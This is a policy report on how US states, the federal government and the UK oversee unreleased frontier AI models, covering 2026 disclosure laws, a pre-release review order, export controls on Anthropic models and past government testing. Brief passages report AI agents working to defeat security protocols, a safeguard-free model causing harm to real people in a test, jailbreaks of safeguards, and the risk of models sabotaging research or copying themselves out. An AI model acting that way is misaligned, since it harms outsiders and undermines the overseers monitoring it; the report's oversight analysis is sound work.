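| New York | Summaries on the same dates | Report due by 4 April | Probably no report required |
| Illinois | Summaries on the same dates, then an audit | Report due by 4 April | No report required |
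| EU | A detailed Model Report if internal use counts as placing the model on the market; otherwise only the lab's general framework | Report due if it counts as a serious incident | Report due if it is a serious cybersecurity breach |
| US federal statute | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

If nothing goes wrong, state officials hear about internal use of the model after two months at the earliest. The March summary has to cover it only if the lab has assessed it by then. Even if it has, the lab might report only that the risk from internal models remains low, without revealing that there is a new one. A lab that reported every six months, on 30 June and 31 December, would send its first summary on the day it retired the model. SB 53 doesn't specify whether such a schedule is "reasonable".

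The Illinois auditor might examine the model's records later in the year. If the auditor delivered the report on 1 December, the lab would have to publish a redacted version by 31 December, six months after retiring the model. The public could first learn of the model from that version, if the redactions didn't remove every mention of it. In California and New York, the public might never find out, because the lab has to publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model outside the company.

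If the lab had given the model to even one customer in March, it would have had to publish a transparency report with summaries of its risk assessments. That would be true even if the model and its dangers were exactly the same and the lab used the model for mostly the same things.

### Filings and enforcement so far

Labs can submit internal-use summaries and critical incident reports through Cal OES's online portal, according to the agency's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. It is not public how many summaries Cal OES has received or which labs sent them. No fines under SB 53 appear to be public either. This could mean that the labs are complying, that the attorney general is still investigating, or that nobody outside the labs can tell when they don't comply. New York and Illinois can't enforce their laws yet because the laws haven't taken effect.

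*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment in November, lists basic questions California still has to answer about carrying out the law. These include which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Some contributors have since moved to Cal OES, Anthropic and OpenAI, so the report draws on people close to both the state government and the labs.

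Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while government bodies can verify the companies' claims. So far, California has done more to establish the trust than to provide for verification. SB 53 requires Cal OES to review incident reports but doesn't give it the power to inspect a model or demand the tests behind a summary. Their report concludes that California needs better ways to evaluate models and must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

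California has begun to create those checks. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. Later that month, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited AI agents that had worked to defeat companies' security protocols. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published on 18 November, proposes mandatory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, which would cover models before release. These recommendations are not yet law.

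The first official figures should come in 2027, when Cal OES must start publishing a yearly report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report will give combined figures for the incidents without naming the labs. The attorney general must publish a similar report on whistleblowers. Neither report has to include the number of internal-use summaries the labs have sent.

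## How does the US government's pre-release review work, and how voluntary is it?

The US government's pre-release review is formally voluntary, but labs know that the government has other ways to stop a release. No statute covers unreleased models, so the federal government relies on an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order invites labs to give the government their most capable models shortly before release, and it rules out mandatory licensing. But ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline, and by the end of June OpenAI was waiting for officials to clear GPT-5.6 for general release.

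### What the executive order asks of labs

Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to set up a review that works as follows:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests of how well AI models can hack.
2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Labs can ask whether a model they are still developing qualifies.
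3. The lab gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The lab and the government together choose those partners, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

A lab can decline to take part. The order states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. This limits what officials can do under section 3, but not what they can do under other laws. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

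The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was unusually good at designing pathogens or automating AI research, but ordinary at hacking, would fall outside the order's definition. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of other gaps, such as developers declining to take part or the review being too short to find the risks. It also notes that collecting sensitive details of several labs' models in federal systems would give attackers a new target.

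The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, which may be long before the public does. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order neither defines a trusted partner nor limits how long partners can have the model to themselves. The lab and the government could follow every step without the lab ever releasing the model to anyone else.

Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days. The law firm A&O Shearman describes the cut to 30 days as a compromise between the administration's national security and anti-regulation factions. Trump had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, O'Brien reported for the Associated Press.

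The length of the review would have mattered for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff started using on 24 February and partners received on 7 April. A 30-day review could have started as late as 8 March, 12 days after internal use began, without delaying partners' access. A 90-day review would have delayed their access until 25 May, even if it had started on the first day of internal use.

### CAISI stops publishing its findings

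CAISI, the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models, used to publish some of its findings. About a week after Trump signed the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those officials. CAISI was expected to continue testing models internally.

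This was an instruction within the government, so the labs had no say in it. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI a week earlier. Some officials also thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did. The public lost one of its few independent sources of information about frontier models just as the government became more involved in deciding who could use them.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

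Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. The administration tried and failed to get the company to pause the release, according to an official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

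Export controls normally restrict what leaves the country, but can also restrict foreigners' access within it. Checking every user's nationality would have been difficult, partly because many people use Anthropic's models through other companies' software. Anthropic instead switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

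Transformer argues that officials knew this would happen and wanted to block Fable 5 for everyone, including Americans. An official told Axios that the model had to stay "locked down" until the government had strengthened its own security. That reason has little to do with users' nationality, which supports Transformer's reading.

The directive also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it restricted internal use as well as sales. No other known federal action in 2026 limited a lab's use of its own model as clearly.

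The government published no evidence for its decision. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, which essentially asked Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and said it revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. In AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University, said almost nobody in his field thought the action had a factual basis. The public evidence favours Anthropic, but nearly all of it comes from Anthropic and people who had seen the same research, and officials may have known more.

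Early access did not prevent the dispute. Anthropic said it had spent weeks before the launch working with the US government, UK AISI and private testers to look for weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards. Either the government's testers missed the jailbreak, or other officials later took it more seriously than the testers had.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while Fable 5 stayed offline even though it has the stronger filters. This decision makes sense if officials feared that the public would get round those filters, because a short list of vetted users was then a lower risk.

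The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 came back the next day with extra filters on cybersecurity requests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with the company for the previous two weeks. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

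### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before the planned launch. It expected that it might have to stagger the release, but it did not expect the government to approve each customer and allow only about 20 at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

The request to OpenAI came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. Axios' source said officials had stepped in because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability, not because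 they had decided to be stricter in general.

OpenAI agreed and launched the model on 26 June as a limited preview. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. But OpenAI also wrote that this process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, developers and businesses. Chief executive Sam Altman called the limits "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone that day.

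On 8 July the administration gave what Axios called a "green light" for a broad launch of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI released it the next day, 13 days after the preview began. The threshold for covered models wasn't due until August, so officials had restricted GPT-5.6 before they finished deciding which models the review should cover.

The table separates what the government ordered from what it asked for and what the labs accepted.

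| Date in 2026 | Action | Ordered, requested or agreed? |
|---|---|---|
| By 9 June | CAISI pauses its public reports | Ordered, within the government |
| Before 12 June | Officials ask Anthropic to pause its release | Requested; Anthropic declined, according to an official |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Ordered, under export controls |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers | Requested; OpenAI agreed |
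| 26 June | Mythos 5 returns for a small group | Permitted, with other restrictions still in force |
| 30 June | The export controls end | Agreed, after Anthropic accepted security commitments |
| 8 July | Officials clear GPT-5.6 for broad release | Approved, though no known law required approval |

Anthropic's 30 June agreement was the least voluntary of these, because its best public model was off the market while it negotiated. OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but it had just seen what happened to a competitor that reportedly had refused.

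### What is known about the August framework

The order required officials to write a framework for the review by 1 August. They finished it on time but didn't publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order makes the benchmark and the threshold secret but doesn't classify the framework. A White House official told Axios that the government would not necessarily "broadcast" a document just because it was unclassified.

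On 4 August officials went through the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of what the public knows about it comes from people briefed on those meetings, who spoke to Axios' *Scoop*. They said the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". That definition might cover risks other than hacking, whereas the order's wording does not.

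The framework excludes open models, whose weights developers publish, and says that nothing in it restricts them after release. The exclusion has a practical justification, since nobody can recall published weights and American restrictions would not stop people from downloading Chinese models. But the inability to recall weights is also a reason to examine an open model before its release, when the government could still act on what it found. Stan (2026) complains in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies have read the rules while open-source developers were mostly left out.

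During the review, the model would be in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and "employees" would have limited access. Axios does not specify whether these are the lab's employees or the government's. Limiting access for government employees would be an ordinary precaution against leaks and theft. But limiting access for the lab's employees would interrupt internal use for up to a month, which would give a lab that relied on its newest model for research a strong reason not to take part.

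Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. On its behalf, Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products and which customers get them, without congressional oversight. Two weeks after the group sued, the government handed over 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they told him very little.

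On 30 October the government refused to release any of 30 further records, despite an agreement it had reached with the nonprofit in September, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. It did have to list them, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list:

- the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July
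- a draft of the executive order from 24 May, which the government cites as its record on the legal authority for the framework
- 28 messages to labs, dated 25 June to 17 September, naming trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release

The earliest of those messages was sent the day before OpenAI's limited launch, five weeks before the framework was finished. Officials were therefore approving partners before they had final written rules for doing so. The last was sent two weeks after GPT-6 Astra's release, so approvals continued after the summer's disputes. The list doesn't name the labs or models.

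The government said that releasing the framework could cause "grave damage to national security" and that the names of trusted partners came from labs' confidential customer lists. The reason for withholding the names is easier to accept, because a published list would show thieves which organisations had access to a powerful hacking tool. The national security claim is hard to assess without seeing the framework, but seven pages of general rules seem less likely to help an attacker than the benchmark would. In early December 2026 the framework still appeared to be unpublished, and no court was known to have ruled on the refusal.

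### Why the review misses earlier internal models

At the August meetings, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This timing makes sense if the purpose is to protect the public from misuse, because testers would examine nearly the same model and filters that customers would get. Results from an early snapshot might be out of date by launch.

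But the lab may have been using earlier versions of a model for months before the government receives it. If the government had received Astra 30 days before its launch on 3 September, it would have started testing on 4 August. By then, an internal version had produced the ten proofs that OpenAI published. OpenAI may have briefed officials sooner, but the framework, as reported, gave it no reason to hand over the model itself any earlier.

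The review may also never reach a model that a lab doesn't intend to release. The 30 days are counted back from a planned release to trusted partners, so without a planned release there is no date to count from. A lab could use the model for a year to build its successor, then submit only the successor. The order lets labs ask about models under development, so officials could have invited earlier versions without changing the order, but they reportedly prefer nearly finished models.

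Confidential state summaries may cover this earlier period, but they don't give anyone access to the model. Officials get that access in the federal review, though they probably don't see the model's history. Neither process would let them test, for example, a snapshot that staff used in March and replaced in May.

### Is this licensing in practice?

The government's best argument is that it dealt quickly with an urgent problem. Models could suddenly find serious flaws in software that hospitals, banks and the government itself depend on, and no statute gave any agency a process for reviewing them. The government set up an informal arrangement in weeks, while a law could have taken years. In the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House presents the order as a partnership with industry and denies that the administration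 picks winners and losers. GPT-5.6's short delay supports the claim that officials wanted to check powerful models, not suppress them.

Many critics think the partnership is effectively compulsory. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote on 26 June that the order had created an involuntary licensing system in practice. In his post, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he added that nobody knew what a lab had to do to get a licence. He thought even the administration didn't know which safety standards would satisfy it for a model as capable as Mythos.

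The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches a similar conclusion from the political left. In it, Adam Conner calls the export controls an implicit threat to every future frontier model. He worries that a president could give one political party early access to a model, or delay a competitor of a company in which the president's family had invested. There is no evidence that either has happened. Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that its action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. In an October Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), he was still asking which models the framework covered and whether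 it stopped labs from sharing models with foreign governments.

The libertarian Cato Institute objects mainly to the secrecy. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, argues that the point of an outside evaluation is to let the public trust a model, which is impossible if nobody can see the criteria or the results. People may suspect that the decision depended on whether a lab has friends or enemies in government. He also asks whether a lab that made a false safety claim would still be liable for harm if the government had approved the model.

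Others find the review too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order was voluntary and did almost nothing to protect Americans, according to California Insider. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, said the companies could not be trusted to do the right thing voluntarily. These complaints are compatible with Ball's and Conner's, because a system can fail to guarantee that officials see a dangerous model and still let them punish a lab they dislike.

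In June and July, the government came close to requiring the two labs with the most capable closed models to get permission before offering them, as a licensing law would. Anthropic needed permission to restore its models, and OpenAI waited for clearance to sell GPT-5.6 widely. A licensing law normally also tells companies how to get permission, but there were no published criteria for either lab to meet and no formal way to appeal.

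"Licensing in practice" therefore fairly describes those two months, but only for a few labs, since developers of open models and of less advanced systems could release what they liked. It is less clear whether the phrase fits the rest of the year. Officials continued to clear trusted partners until at least mid-September, but no further export order against a lab's model has become public. The government may have become more relaxed, or labs may now agree to its requests before it needs to issue an order.

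### How fear of retaliation affects a voluntary request

Suppose a lab gets a request like the one OpenAI received. If it agrees, it loses 13 days of general sales. If it refuses, it may lose nothing, or it may face a shutdown like Anthropic's, which De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, puts at 19 days. Let p be the lab's estimate of the chance of a shutdown. Counting only lost days, it should agree if

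19p > 13, or p > 0.68

By this measure, agreeing makes sense only if a shutdown is more likely than not. But each day of a recall harms the lab more than a day of delay, because customers have already built the model into their products. If it does twice as much harm, agreeing makes sense once the chance of a shutdown exceeds 34%. That threshold is lower still if the government might also punish the lab in other ways, such as by cancelling contracts.

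Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gives labs a reason to take that last possibility seriously. The company had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any such restriction and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Conner suggests that OpenAI had both this dispute and the export controls in mind when it agreed to limit GPT-5.6.

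Courts have disagreed about the designation. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. A lab that thinks the government is retaliating against it may win in one court and lose in another, and both rulings could come months after a product launch.

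None of this proves that the export controls were retaliation. The government also restricted OpenAI, with which it had a better relationship, and cited the models' hacking abilities in both cases. It used a harsher method against Anthropic, but Fable 5 was already on sale and Anthropic had reportedly refused to pause it, whereas OpenAI had not yet launched its model. A neutral government might have treated the two labs differently for those reasons. But a lab can fear retaliation without proof of it, and secret criteria make it harder for officials to show that they would treat any company the same way.

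Large labs may also have reasons to welcome the review. Just Security argues that they can use the government's approval to look responsible, help write the rules and keep smaller competitors out. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) said in June that the government might use early access to extract concessions from labs. Both could be true, because a lab might accept some unwelcome demands in return for a say in the rules.

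### Rules the government could publish

De Mooy accepts that reviewing models with advanced hacking abilities is reasonable. She points out that the US government has for decades published technical thresholds in its export rules, such as encryption key length, while keeping its assessment methods secret. For AI, officials could say which kinds of automated attack trigger a review without revealing the test questions. Londoño also accepts that some details should stay secret, but not the definition of a covered model.

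A lab could train a model to score just below a published threshold. De Mooy would therefore combine a simple public measure, such as training compute, with secret tests and further checks whenever post-training changes what a model can do.

She also proposes a fixed time limit, after which the lab could release the model unless the government gave its reasons for continuing the restriction and cited a law that allowed it to do so. Officials would have to explain each decision in writing, and labs could appeal to another government body. The public would get yearly figures on how many models the government had reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended.

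These changes would make the review fairer to labs and easier for outsiders to judge, but most would apply only after a lab submits a model. To cover models used only internally, the government would also need to start the review when a lab's staff begin using a model.

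## Have labs shared unreleased models with governments in the past?

Since 2023, labs have let officials test many models, almost always shortly before release. A review that began when a lab's staff started using a model would be new for both the labs and the government. Most of what the public knows about these tests comes from the labs and agencies involved, which rarely say how many days the testers had.

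### The 2023 voluntary commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to test new models for dangers such as biological and cyber misuse before release, partly with independent experts, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then available.

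The companies did not promise to give any government a model. A lab could keep its word by hiring private testers and publishing a system card at launch. The promise that dealt most directly with unreleased models was to protect their weights from theft. Nobody had the job of checking whether the companies kept their promises.

### What Executive Order 14110 required

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, made some of this sharing mandatory. It told the Commerce Department to require developers to report their current and planned training, how they protected the weights, and the results of their red-team tests, which are structured attempts to find a model's flaws. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from companies for national defence.

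*Executive Order 14110* (2023) set an interim reporting threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Until official testing guidance existed, labs had to report what they had found about biological weapons, software exploits, a model's ability to influence events, and self-replication. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and computing power. A cluster just large enough to be reported could in theory do 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days, so officials would have known where the next frontier models could be trained.

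None of these duties depended on a release, so a lab had to report while it was still training a model, even if it never meant to sell it. No other federal measure has come as close to a general duty to disclose unreleased models. But the order required labs to share information, not to give the government access to their models. The interim rule covered the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted", so a lab that had done little testing had little to report. This is also the main weakness of California's internal-use summaries.

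How much the labs reported isn't public. The White House said in January 2024 that the Commerce Department had begun to require reports, and in September the department proposed a rule to make them quarterly but never finalized it. The labs may have filed few reports. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about a fifth of the 10²⁶ operations that triggered reporting, and models above that threshold became common only later, although labs would also have had to report any runs above it that they were planning.

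President Trump rescinded the order within hours of taking office in January 2025. According to *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026), he counted the reporting duty among his predecessor's most "radical practices". Loesel, a think tank analyst who opposes mandatory review, wrote in May 2026 that the same administration was reportedly building something similar and "arguably more intrusive".

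### Britain's early trouble getting access

In June 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would give the UK "early or priority access" to their models for safety research. The UK set up its testing institute, now UK AISI, that November. In April 2024 Politico reported that the institute still could not test most new models before release, and that Google DeepMind was the only big lab that had allowed some early access. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to implement.

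Some of the difficulty was practical, because a new agency had to build its tests and agree on security and confidentiality with each company. Britain also had no law requiring labs to cooperate. Access improved in June 2024, when Anthropic said that UK AISI had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launch and shared the results with its American counterpart.

### The 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

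The US institute, which the Trump administration renamed CAISI in 2025, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The agreements provided for access to major new models before and after release. The American and British institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that October, and OpenAI's o1, released in December.

These two tests are among the best documented because the agencies published the results themselves within weeks of each launch. o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best of the other models tested. The American testers used publicly known jailbreaks to get past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases. Neither lab is known to have delayed its launch because of the results.

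### When did Google share Gemini 2.5 Pro?

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. That August, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Companies that signed the commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 promised, among other things, to explain how governments were involved, "if at all", in assessing their models.

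Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that UK AISI had been among the model's testers. Time magazine reported that the institute received the model only after its public release. Both statements can be true, because Google did not say that the institute tested the model before the release.

The Seoul commitments don't clearly require a lab to give a government its model before release, so the lawmakers' complaint about the late model card was stronger than their complaint about UK AISI. The episode is still a reason to read labs' statements about government testing carefully, because a lab can truthfully say that a government tested its model even if the testers had no chance to influence the launch.

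### The 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI

Google had no publicly announced testing agreement with CAISI until 5 May 2026, when the agency signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

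The new agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release. Developers may provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). This wording lets the company decide what to send. About a month later, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports, so outsiders have had little chance to learn which models the three companies have handed over.

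### What testers got, and what they found because of it

A tester with ordinary access sees what a customer would see, which is enough to test the filters. But when a filter blocks a request, the tester can't tell what the model could have done. Agencies therefore ask for versions with the filters off, or "helpful-only" versions that have not been trained to refuse.

In one such test by UK AISI, disclosed in early August 2026, Mythos 5 ran without its safeguards and with internet access, and carried out sustained and potentially harmful activity against real people and organisations. 吕 (2026), in *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes this as one of the incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Because the test also put outsiders at risk, an agency that asks for a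 model without safeguards needs containment as good as a lab's.

Internal documents help testers find weaknesses faster. OpenAI gave UK AISI the design of its monitoring system, its policy on biological content and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the institute had found more than a dozen weaknesses in its biological safeguards. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. It later found two new flaws in the released version that could have let an attacker take over that computer. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

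No lab is publicly known to have given a government the weights of an unreleased model. With the weights, an agency could retrain the model or study its internal workings without the lab watching. The agency would also have to guard the weights, which are extremely valuable.

### What labs told the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a rough comparison between labs. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts used it to grade the companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese lab Z.ai also answered a survey from the institute, but xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral did not. Three of those four got failing grades overall, so the survey probably makes the industry look more open than it is.

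| Company | Model its answer refers to | Government testers named | Private testers named |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | CAISI and UK AISI | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and others |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AISI | None in the answer, which refers readers to its system cards |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis |
| Meta | Not specified | None | Scale AI, Apollo Research, Irregular and others |
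| Z.ai | Not specified | None | None; it commissioned no outside testing |

Google introduced its list with the word "including", so it may have left some testers out. The companies also supplied these answers themselves, though other documents support some of them.

OpenAI gave testers early versions and final candidates of GPT-5.5, and said the highest level of access was a helpful-only model. Google switched off the filters relevant to each tester's subject. Access to weights did not come up in any of the answers. Two companies said the longest continuous access lasted between two and three weeks, less than the 30 days in the June executive order.

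Labs also control much of what testers can publish. OpenAI must approve anything testers publish about the period before a model's release, and it has the final say over its system cards. OpenAI also says that some evaluators, including the two government bodies, prefer to keep some of their full findings private. Google publishes its own summaries of the testing.

The survey records only two companies' answers about internal deployment. OpenAI said outside testers had finished after broad internal deployment, when many teams were already using the model for normal work. The other company said they had finished before broad deployment. OpenAI also wrote that strong hacking skills make internal use itself risky, because a model inclined to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company might succeed. It described a system that monitors all the conversations and reasoning of its standard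 internal coding agents. The index recommends that OpenAI evaluate these risks before broad internal use.

The survey asked about each company's most capable *publicly deployed* model, so Anthropic answered for Opus 4.7, although it had already announced the more capable Mythos Preview. A lab could get full marks on the questions about outside testing without showing anyone outside the lab its best model.

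### The White House and the British testers

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to UK AISI. Citing the Financial Times, Kelly (2026) wrote in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, and that similar American organisations had received the model. Fable 5.1 was public, so UK AISI lacked only Mythos 5.1, the version with looser safeguards. Anthropic said in the system card that it gives outside evaluators versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both.

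On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg the next day. An American official said the aim was to secure US systems first, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in June that UK AISI had helped test Fable 5 before its launch. The policy may have been newer than the official implied, or US agencies may have tested that model first.

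The American concern is reasonable, since a model that can find flaws in government software is sensitive, and every additional copy or account adds to the risk of a leak. But testing in sequence leaves less time for whoever goes second. If a lab allows 30 days before release and US agencies use all of them, British testers get none. UK AISI was also still publishing findings, unlike CAISI.

Anthropic appears to have complied. When it launched Mythos 5.1, it said that the model was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the government to widen access. OpenAI declined to comment, so it is unknown whether it complied. On 22 September the two companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, suggests that UK AISI did not get early access to these models either, but neither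 company had replied to his questions. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House did not respond to Reuters.

The administration then changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again give the British early access. The request had been public for 17 days. UK AISI had lost its access even though British policy had not changed and neither lab, apparently, wanted to withdraw it.

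### Models with no release planned

The table lists the main models that governments are known to have tested, or might have been expected to test.

| Model | What governments got | Before release? | Public release planned? | Who said so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Access for UK AISI | Yes | Yes | Anthropic |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Access for both institutes | Yes | Yes | Both institutes |
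| o1 | Access for both institutes | Yes | Yes | Both institutes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Access for UK AISI | Reportedly not | Yes | Google; Time on the timing |
| GPT-5.5 | Early and final versions for both | Yes | Yes | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Access for government testers | Not clear | No, partners only | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Access for both governments | Yes, by weeks | Yes, as Fable 5 | Anthropic |
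| GPT-5.6 | Access for US officials | Yes, by about a month | Yes | Axios |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | Nothing known | | No | |

Of the eight launches with known government access, only Mythos Preview had no public release planned, and it was still going to dozens of partners. There is no publicly known case of a government testing a model that a lab intended to keep for its own staff. Unreported cases could exist, since classified briefings or tests may have taken place and labs have to send California confidential summaries.

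Model 2 is the clearest test so far. Anthropic disclosed it in its risk report of 14 August 2026 and said it had no current plans to release the model. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) says that Model 2 was more capable than Mythos 5 and that staff used it heavily. According to 吕, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a set of 449 research problems from Anthropic's own work, and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a system that could fully replace its technical staff would score at least 85%.

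Anyone, including governments, could read this, but there is no public evidence that officials tried the model. The plan may have changed since then. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 eighteen days later and Mythos 5.2 in November, and either could be a version of Model 2.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a part on unreleased models and another on the review that precedes internal use. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked some of the report as outside reviewers for METR, not for a government, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. The reviewers expect better terms in future.

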